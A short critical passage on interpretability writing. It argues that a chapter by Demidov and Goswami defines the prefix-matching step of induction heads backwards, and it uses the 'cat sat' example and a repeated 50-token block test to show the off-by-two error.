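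The chapter Demidov wrote with Goswami shows how easy it is to describe the mechanism backwards. In their example, "cat sat" appears early in a text, and the model should predict "sat" when it reaches "cat" again, so the head has to attend to the earlier "sat". But they define prefix matching as attending to tokens "that were followed by the current one", which would be the token before the first "cat". In the test with a repeated block of 50 random tokens, a head that fits their definition would attend 51 positions back instead of 49.
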